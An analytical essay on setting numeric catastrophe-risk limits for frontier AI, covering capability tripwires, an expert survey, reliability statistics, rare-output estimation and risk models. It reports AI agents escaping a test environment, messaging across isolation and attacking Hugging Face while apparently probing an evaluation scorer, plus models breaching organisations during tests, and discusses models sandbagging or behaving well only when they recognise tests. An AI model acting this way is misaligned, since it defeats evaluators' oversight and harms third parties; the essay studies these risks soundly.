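People exposed to a risk can object to "one percent per year" more easily than to "low". Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, invite developers who think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief in public. They expect critics to call any such number wrong, which they say "is, to some extent, the whole point." They also suspect that developers avoid publishing numbers because honest ones would look unacceptable, though a developer might also have no figure that it trusts.

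An exchange from 2023 shows how numbers can help people locate a disagreement. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated that very good safety policies could cut the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. One reader called this "wild" and forecast that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk only from about 60 to about 50 percent. The figures made it obvious how far apart the two were, and they traced much of the gap to how much a pause of several years would help. The reader has since withdrawn the forecast. But stating a limit as a number doesn't enable the public to make a developer respond to objections.

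### What can go wrong

The main argument against a number is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough, partly because there are few past incidents to learn from. A rule that compares an estimate with a limit can't be more reliable than the estimate. Suppose estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true risk about two times in three, with lognormal errors that are equally common in both directions. A developer whose true risk is 0.3 percent would then fail a one percent limit about 30 percent of the time, and one whose true risk is 3 percent would pass about 32 percent of the time.

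Collman and colleagues reply that an organisation should put a number on its uncertainty even when the number is a guess, and revise it as understanding improves. They are right that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the problem, since a developer that releases a model because the risk is "low" relies on the same poor evidence. This supports making estimates, but it doesn't show that a single estimate should decide whether a model is released.

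Campos goes further, arguing that a developer must show that its risk is acceptable and that being unable to do so is itself a failure. If he is right, poor estimates are a reason for developers to wait rather than to drop the limit. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers must demonstrate safety or regulators must demonstrate danger, since large uncertainty counts against whichever side has the burden of proof.

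A related objection is that AI models, like electricity, have so many uses that a developer can't foresee all the consequences and shouldn't have to answer for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but point out that the same problem arises in criminal and tort law, which address it by holding people responsible for only some of the effects they cause. A limit on AI risk could likewise cover only certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm where no other company in the chain could be held accountable.

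Precise figures can also seem more reliable than they are. An estimate of 0.8 percent looks like a measurement even if it came from multiplying several guesses together. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the subjectivity of the process to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise forecasts of human extinction on similar grounds. Publishing a range helps, because few readers would mistake "between 0.1 and 5 percent" for a measurement, though news reports may well quote only one figure from it. A verbal standard such as "strong argument" also sounds authoritative, and it gives a sceptical reader less to challenge.

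A stated limit may also make a very high risk look approved. A limit of a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster that kills 1 percent of humanity would allow 800,000 expected deaths per year. A developer at 0.9 percent could announce that it complied, and many people would conclude that its models were safe. Christiano had a similar worry about the name "responsible scaling policy", which he thought might create a false sense of security. He found it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible". Stating the risk as a number, however, made that complaint possible.

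Several industries reduce this problem by setting two limits instead of one. An activity above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to make it safer. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This principle, called ALARP for "as low as reasonably practicable", goes back to a British law of 1974. If the upper limit for AI were 1 percent, a developer at 0.9 percent would still have to adopt every safeguard that passed the cost test. According to Koessler and colleagues, critics call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifling innovation. Deciding what is "grossly disproportionate" also requires the kind of qualitative judgment that the number was supposed to replace.

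The last worry is that if a model's release depends on the risk estimate, an hour spent arguing that the risk is 0.9 percent instead of 1.1 percent may help the company more than an hour spent making the model safer. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies bring in outside assessors, or have different people estimate each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the overall estimate, though somebody still has to choose the steps and combine the answers. Capability thresholds create a similar temptation, because a company can argue that a worrying test result doesn't count.

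### Capability triggers as the rival

The main alternative to a limit on probability is the capability threshold, which METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the core of a safety framework. Christiano, who was then refining and promoting the idea, praised Anthropic's first policy for specifying concrete test results that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. He also called the tests extremely rough and wanted better ones that were more clearly related to risk.

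Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, developed it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He calls a capability threshold a tripwire and the promise attached to it an if-then commitment. In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests counting anything above 10 percent as substantial. The person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

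The experiment that would settle whether a model has this ability is out of the question, because people would have to make and release real weapons. Karnofsky describes several substitutes:

- Volunteers with and without the model's help could attempt comparable laboratory tasks that involve a less dangerous organism.
- A human expert could play the part of a future model and advise volunteers over a chat service. Researchers would learn which steps are hardest and could turn the transcripts into automated tests.
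- Testers could simply ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

The questions are much easier than advising on a whole weapon, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a useful adviser. A good score shows that the model needs a harder test, not that it is dangerous. Because all these tests are approximate, a developer can leave a margin by strengthening its safeguards when a model gets close to the tripwire.

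People can accept this scheme without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. Those who think dangerous capabilities will arrive soon would expect it to bring in important safeguards, while those who think they will never arrive would expect little expense beyond testing. The scheme also helps with planning, because a company that foresees a capability in two years knows which protections it has to build by then.

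But the scheme works only if tests reveal a dangerous ability before someone uses it. Collman and colleagues object that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails today might succeed after further training, and a capable one might deliberately underperform. Karnofsky accepts that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He adds that tripwires are a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, and that some of the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of.

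The details of these approaches also involve probabilities. Karnofsky's tripwire includes a 10 percent chance of success, and his conditions for safe deployment again express likelihood in words. A determined attacker must "reliably fail" to get the dangerous advice, and it must be "highly unlikely" that terrorists could obtain the model's weights. Christiano also supported his confidence in Anthropic's trigger with a probability, putting the chance that it would go off before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%".

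Someone also has to decide where to put the tripwire. In a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky noted that most attempts to identify tripwires had so far come from companies' own policies. Campos discusses one proposal that sets the danger point at a model's ability to bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of a specialist in making biological weapons. He asks whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10 percent of them. A tester could measure either percentage, but deciding which is low enough requires a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, and test results can't settle that.

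### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company, or ideally a regulator, first sets the risk thresholds. The company then builds risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and uses them to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed its threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes a capability threshold, and the company must apply those safeguards when a model reaches it. When the company decides whether to train or release a model, it relies mainly on whether the model has crossed the capability threshold and whether the safeguards are in place. The closest precedent is American nuclear regulation, in which officials use numerical safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

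The risk threshold is supposed to inform these choices without determining them. A company should also draw on expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as several independent layers of protection. It may even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates.

Koessler and colleagues also allow for comparing a model's estimated risk directly with the limit, in case the capability thresholds are badly placed or out of date. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release, but the release wouldn't be stopped automatically. If estimates become more reliable, the limit should count for more in the decision.

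We can test whether this proposal avoids the estimation problem by working through a simple case. Let $n$ be the number of serious attempts per year to build a catastrophic weapon with a model's help, $q$ the chance that an attempt succeeds if the safeguards don't stop it, and $b$ the chance that they fail to stop it. If the attempts are independent, every success causes a catastrophe and nobody could succeed without the model, the annual risk is

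$$P = 1 - (1 - qb)^n$$

Suppose the capability threshold is at Karnofsky's level, so that $q$ is 10 percent. To keep $P$ at 1 percent, the safeguards have to be this effective:

| Serious attempts per year | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 20 | 99.5% |
| 200 | 99.95% |

A developer can get some evidence about $q$ from trials with volunteers and about $b$ from people who try to break its safeguards. It can't test $n$, the number of attempts, because that depends on the intentions of strangers. Yet if there are 200 attempts instead of 2, the largest share the safeguards may let through falls from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. The proposal therefore moves the problem of estimating these uncertain quantities from the release decision to the setting of the capability threshold.

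Estimating the risk in advance has some value. The company can make the estimate before it has a particular model to sell, and outsiders have more time to examine it. At release, staff can concentrate on questions that tests can partly answer. But the estimate goes out of date as attackers change or as society improves its defences. A company may also keep a threshold despite estimates that count against it, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk limit made any difference unless the company publishes both the estimates and its reasons.

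The proposal is weakest once a model crosses a threshold, which OpenAI could not rule out for Astra in August 2026. The company can then either rely on the level of protection it worked out in advance, which rests on an old guess about $n$, or work the level out again, which means estimating the risk directly.

### The Oxford survey

Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about many of these choices in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In September and October 2024, they invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them.

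| Statement, in shortened form | Average rating |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within the thresholds | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
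| The limitations of model evaluations are a challenge | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents wanted models that exceed a risk threshold to receive closer scrutiny, but on average they neither supported nor opposed an automatic ban. They favoured numerical thresholds only moderately, and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed with them, the largest neutral share for any statement. They supported separate limits for unacceptable risk (1.25) and broadly acceptable risk (0.91), with risks in between kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP, 0.90). They didn't want governments to set thresholds alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include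 companies, governments, academics and affected people (1.08).

Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds because they consider the results of model evaluations much less uncertain than risk estimates. The survey's respondents rated the weaknesses of evaluations as almost exactly as serious a challenge as the lack of reliable risk estimates. These ratings don't measure error, so they don't refute the recommendation, but they suggest that the advantage of capability thresholds is less secure than Koessler and colleagues imply.

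Schuett also co-wrote the proposal, and many of the statements follow its categories. The researchers acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, so the questionnaire may have implied that they were desirable. A separate public consultation with 45 participants used open questions, and some answers were more sceptical. One participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

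Respondents from the private sector were roughly neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70). The difference might reflect private-sector respondents' self-interest or their better sense of how hard the risks would be to estimate. But many private-sector firms don't develop AI, and only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their background came from the private sector.

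## What testing and a clean record can show about a rare catastrophe

A developer that claims its risk of causing a catastrophe is under one percent per year could point out that nobody has yet traced a disaster that killed a thousand people to an AI developer, and that companies test their models at length before releasing them. Most of this evidence is the absence of failures. Statisticians can calculate how strongly such evidence supports a claim of low risk, and for rare events the support is usually weaker than people expect.

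### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The standard 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

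If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials give an upper bound of about 3 percent, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to reach the same bound.

Testing on this scale is feasible for some parts of the problem. In the earlier example with 20 serious attempts per year to build a weapon, the safeguards had to stop 99.5 percent of attempts to keep the annual risk at 1 percent. About 600 test attacks without a success would support that figure. With 200 attempts per year, the safeguards had to stop 99.95 percent, which would take about 6,000 test attacks without a success. A developer could run either set, but the strength of the evidence would depend on how closely the test attacks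 resembled real ones.

For the limit as a whole, each trial is a year of a developer's activity. A developer would need 299 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, because solving $0.99^n = 0.05$ gives $n \approx 298.1$.

| Clean developer-years | 95% upper bound on annual risk | Odds in favour of a 1% risk over a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
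| 1 | 95% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 17 to 1 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 14,000 to 1 |
| 299 | 1.0% | over 2 trillion to 1 |

The last column shows how strongly the record favours one hypothesis over another. A developer with a 1 percent annual risk has a 0.99 probability of a year without a catastrophe, compared with 0.90 for a developer at 10 percent. A clean year therefore favours the lower figure by $0.99/0.90$, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before that year would still give the 10 percent figure a 48 percent chance afterwards. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by $0.10/0.01$, or 10 to 1, and offsetting that would take about 24 clean years.

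Thirty clean years would be fairly strong evidence against an annual risk of 10 percent, but a developer with an annual risk of 5 percent would still have a 21 percent chance of going that long without a catastrophe. Pooling several companies' records would provide evidence faster. Twelve developers with equal and independent risks would accumulate 299 developer-years in about 25 years. But their risks are probably correlated, so twelve clean records from the same year provide less evidence than twelve separate clean years.

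Counting queries instead of years doesn't help either. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, each with the same tiny chance of setting off a catastrophe. To keep the annual risk at 1 percent, that chance has to be about 1 in 36 trillion. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 109 trillion clean queries to show this, which is again roughly 300 years of use.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

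Aviation engineers had this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They asked what someone should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If the observer starts out with no view about the failure rate (in their model, a prior that treats every rate alike), the chance that the program survives another $t$ hours is

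$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. By the same formula, an observer who has seen ten clean years from an AI developer should put the probability of a catastrophe in the eleventh at 1/11, or about 9 percent. That probability would fall to 1 percent only after 99 clean years. This is fewer than 299 years because the 1 percent here is an average over the possible rates, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound.

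Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is really so ignorant, so they also worked out what an observer must believe before a test to be convinced after it. Suppose a program needs an even chance of running for a million hours (about 114 years) without failing, and testers have seen only 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their examples, an observer who ends up convinced that the program meets the requirement must have believed, before the test, that it had a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours. The six weeks of testing raised this to 50 percent, so nearly all of the final confidence came from what the observer already believed.

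A strong prior belief can be reasonable in conventional engineering, where designers can rely on well-understood physics, make parts stronger than necessary, and change a trusted design in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini found that the grounds for such a belief are weaker for software, where a tiny change in the input can cause a completely different result. A development method's good track record doesn't add much either. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails.

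Early AI models couldn't do much, which was one good reason for a strong prior. But that reason weakens as models improve, and the clean record can't replace it.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, in which they calculated how long direct testing would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

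One percent per year is less demanding. It is about one event per million hours, which falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Running side by side, 10,000 copies of an ordinary program could accumulate 299 years of operation in 11 days. An AI developer can run as many copies of its model as it can afford, but it can't copy the attackers, laboratories and police forces in the outside world that help determine whether a catastrophe happens.

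Faster computers have made large simulated tests practical for many programs. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this had shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method for judging each result can be trusted. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that software could never be shown to be more reliable than some fixed figure. What testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence someone wants.

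British nuclear power and civil aviation dealt with these limits differently. According to the 1993 paper, designers following British nuclear guidelines could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection. Civil aviation kept its one-in-a-billion requirement but left software faults out of the calculation and certified software based on good practice instead. The aviation figure that people often cite as a model for AI therefore never covered software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI system.

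### Why AI tests fit the assumptions poorly

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption is hard to satisfy with AI models.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a small example to show how the choice of test cases affects measured accuracy. An image classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Neither sample is representative of the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany, for which the accuracy is 90.7 percent.

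Engineers call a description of how people will use a system its operational profile. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) build the profile into their reliability estimates because the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. For driverless trains, Wiesbrock similarly assigns probabilities to weather, signals and obstacles on the track. A general-purpose chatbot has a much wider range of uses, and its most dangerous users look for inputs that its developer didn't anticipate.

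Rare users are also easy to miss. If 1 in 100,000 requests comes from a skilled attacker, a representative sample of 30,000 requests has about a 74 percent chance of containing none. The developer can test such attacks separately and weight the results by how common they are, but then it has to estimate that frequency.

Tests may also not be independent of one another. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 dangerous requests and rewords each one 30 times. If the versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the 30,000 tests contain only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Deployed copies of a model are not independent either. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so many can fail at once.

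Developers hope to reduce the risk by adding layers of protection, but the layers may fail together. Butler and Finelli discuss a similar idea from the 1980s, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer follows the majority. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle.

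Such shared failures can stay hidden for a long time. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once per 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the chance of a joint failure in any given hour would be about one in ten billion. If joint failures actually occurred once per ten million hours, a tester could run the system for a century and most likely see none. A developer that uses one AI model to check another faces the same difficulty, especially if it trained both on similar data.

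AI models also change frequently. Anthropic published the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about two months apart. A strict analyst would start a new record with each model, while a more lenient one would give the new model some credit for the old one's record. It is hard to say how much credit is right because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. A new AI model may also have abilities that the old one lacked, so the old record is least informative about the dangers that matter most.

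Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They also note that AI systems can reason about their situation and adjust their behaviour accordingly. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation, suggests that this is plausible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

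We can add test recognition to the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about real use, so after $n$ clean tests the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises 99 percent of 30,000 tests, only 300 are informative and the bound rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. The developer doesn't know $r$. It can check the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

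How serious this is depends on the danger. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think developers may be able to justify their tests for misuse, because testers can have advantages over the public, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. If testers can't get dangerous help from that version, ordinary users probably can't either. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, testers would have to find the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that testers have found it. They add that most tests use simpler tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A model's failure at the simpler task is reassuring only if there is no other way to do the dangerous one, and a model may find a way that no human would.

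### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to get more information from each test by measuring how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, starts from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. For a specific answer, researchers can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

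The method is based on how the highest elicitation probability rises as the set of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The probability would then be about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2 percent, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7 percent, for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. They expect this pattern because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood.

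Jones and colleagues tested the method by using a Claude model to generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with the results from larger subsets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of only the most dangerous ones, underestimated it in 72 percent.

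They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86 percent. A developer that looked only for a reliable way to break its safeguards would miss this risk.

These are good results for such small samples, but a factor of ten is a large error near a limit. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue over that distance, but this is hard to check. They assumed the test queries and real ones came from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who learn from their failures. Such attackers probably pose much of the risk that a limit on catastrophe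 is meant to cover.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) had earlier studied a narrower version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They specified which inputs a small model would receive and asked how often its most likely output would be a particular word or word fragment. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another uses measurements of the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to extrapolate to activity that would produce the rare output. In two sets of results, each averaged over eight kinds of text, the best importance-sampling method had between a third and a half of the error of a method that always gave the same estimate.

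*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found serious weaknesses in these methods for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the output, so it estimated the probability as zero. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate it. Earlier researchers had also corrected their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice.

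The researchers' own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with many samples of the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes small random changes to them and repeats the process. If 1 in 10 samples passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or 1 in a million. The method was often more accurate than the best earlier one when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to give higher estimates. A safety regulator might reasonably prefer the older method for that reason, even if it is less accurate.

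All of this work on small models concerns a single output word on a known set of inputs. A harmful answer can take many forms, and a catastrophe also depends on what people do with it. Rare-output methods could eventually estimate one number in a risk model, such as the chance that a safeguard fails, but they can't estimate the annual risk by themselves.

### Near misses as evidence

Nuclear regulators also have very few disasters to learn from, so they study events that could have become disasters. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a stuck valve and a similar mistake by the operators led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

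Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that analyses such accident precursors. Its analysts take a real event and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong and which protections remained. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

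Precursors are useful because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose an industry has ten precursors in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is $10 \times 0.001$, or 0.01 per year, which is at the one percent limit. Ten events put the underlying rate of precursors between about 5 and 18 per year with 95 percent confidence. Most of the uncertainty is in the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe, which has to be estimated with a risk model.

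Several incidents at AI developers in 2026 could be analysed this way. METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July evaluation, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Under a limit on disasters that kill a thousand people, both companies would still have had a clean record for 2026 up to that point. But the incidents show that agents can escape a test environment and that hundreds of copies can misbehave together, both of which would matter in a loss-of-control disaster.

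It is harder to determine how far these incidents should raise an estimate of catastrophic risk. If a developer at 10 percent annual risk were twice as likely to have such an incident as a developer at 1 percent, the incident would favour the higher figure by 2 to 1. About seven years without a catastrophe would cancel that out. If both developers were equally likely to have one, because breaking into a website has little to do with killing thousands of people, the incident would provide no evidence for either figure. Nuclear analysts can settle a similar question with a detailed model of the plant and its remaining protections, but nobody has a comparable model of how an escaped AI agent could cause mass deaths.

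The count of AI incidents is also unreliable. American reactor operators must by law report specified events, but much of what the public knows about these AI incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures. Some incidents took a long time to come to light. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause, and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April. A developer that reports few near misses may therefore have good safeguards, or it may be bad at noticing when its safeguards fail.

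## Estimates built from risk models and safety cases

Nuclear analysts can turn a near miss into a probability because they have a risk model of the plant, which breaks an accident into steps and gives each step a frequency or a probability. An AI developer can build its own risk model and estimate a yearly risk without waiting for disasters. It can also write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Both methods replace one question that nobody can answer directly with many smaller ones that analysts can partly answer using tests and expert judgment. The analysts must then work out how the errors in those answers combine.

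### From scenarios to a yearly probability

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat risk modelling as two tasks that belong together. Analysts build scenarios, which trace the causes leading from a danger to a harm, and they estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. To get a yearly probability for a harm of a given severity, an analyst would:

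1. List the scenarios that could lead to a harm that severe.
2. Split each scenario into steps that must all happen.
3. Give the first step a yearly frequency, and each later step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.
4. Multiply the values within each scenario.
5. Add up the scenarios.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible values to see how uncertain the total is.

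Suppose a developer wants to know the yearly chance that someone uses its AI model to build a weapon that kills at least 1,000 people. In this invented example, people make 20 serious attempts a year, and 5 percent of them get past the safeguards. Of those, 10 percent gain decisive help, without which they would have failed, and 5 percent of the attempts with decisive help succeed. The expected number of disasters per year is

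$$20 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

For a number this small, the chance of at least one disaster is almost the same, about 0.5 percent. If other scenarios, such as an AI agent escaping the developer's control, added another 0.3 percent, the total would be 0.8 percent, which is under a one percent limit.

A scenario that nobody lists adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Touzet and colleagues add that published scenarios tend to cover one kind of danger at a time, and usually not the whole chain from its source to the harm.

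Analysts can also easily forget that each probability depends on the earlier steps. Suppose one of the 20 attempts comes from a skilled group that has a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and the same chance of succeeding once it has help. Each of the other 19 has about a 2.6 percent chance at each step. The average chance across all 20 attempts is still 5 percent at each step, but the expected number of disasters is now about 0.026 per year, five times as high, because the skilled group accounts for half of the attempts that get past the safeguards. An analyst who multiplied the averages would still report 0.5 percent. Touzet and colleagues find that public work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

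### How far off the result can be

No developer could be sure of any of these four values. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, with lognormal errors that are independent of one another. Some of the errors will then cancel out, so the combined error grows with the square root of the number of values. With four values, the factor for the result is

$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$$

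and the 90 percent range runs from $0.5/9$, or about 0.06 percent, to $0.5 \times 9$, or 4.5 percent. The limit of one percent lies well inside this range. There is about a 30 percent chance that the true risk is over the limit, and the mean of the distribution is about 1.2 percent, even though multiplying the best guesses gives 0.5 percent.

The errors may well be correlated. An analyst who underestimates how useful AI models are to attackers will probably set both the chance of decisive help and the chance of success too low. If all four errors always went the same way and were equally large, the factor would be $3^4$, or 81. The range would then run from about 0.006 percent to about 33 percent, which is the chance of at least one disaster in a year when the expected number is 0.4.

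Better evidence about one step narrows the range only a little. If the developer learned exactly what share of attempts gets past its safeguards, and the errors in the other three values were independent, the range would still be about 0.07 to 3.4 percent. To bring the top of the range down to 1 percent, all four values would have to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.4. The developer might reach that accuracy for the safeguards by running test attacks, but no test can provide it for the number of attempts.

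Adding detail doesn't necessarily narrow the range either. If an analyst splits one value with a factor-of-three error into four values that each have the same error, the combined error grows to a factor of nine. Splitting a value is worthwhile only when the analyst knows the parts considerably better than the whole.

The same model works much better for comparisons. Suppose new safeguards cut the share of attempts that get through from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the attackers don't change and the remaining attempts are no more skilled than before, the risk from this scenario falls to a fifth of what it was, whatever the other values are. A developer can therefore learn which safeguard is worth building without knowing whether the risk is above or below the limit.

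### Risk models for AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI has gone furthest towards building such models in public. It published a general method and applied it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The paper first models each type of attack as it would happen without AI. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, and sets the baseline values from data. It then estimates how each value changes when attackers have an AI model of a given ability.

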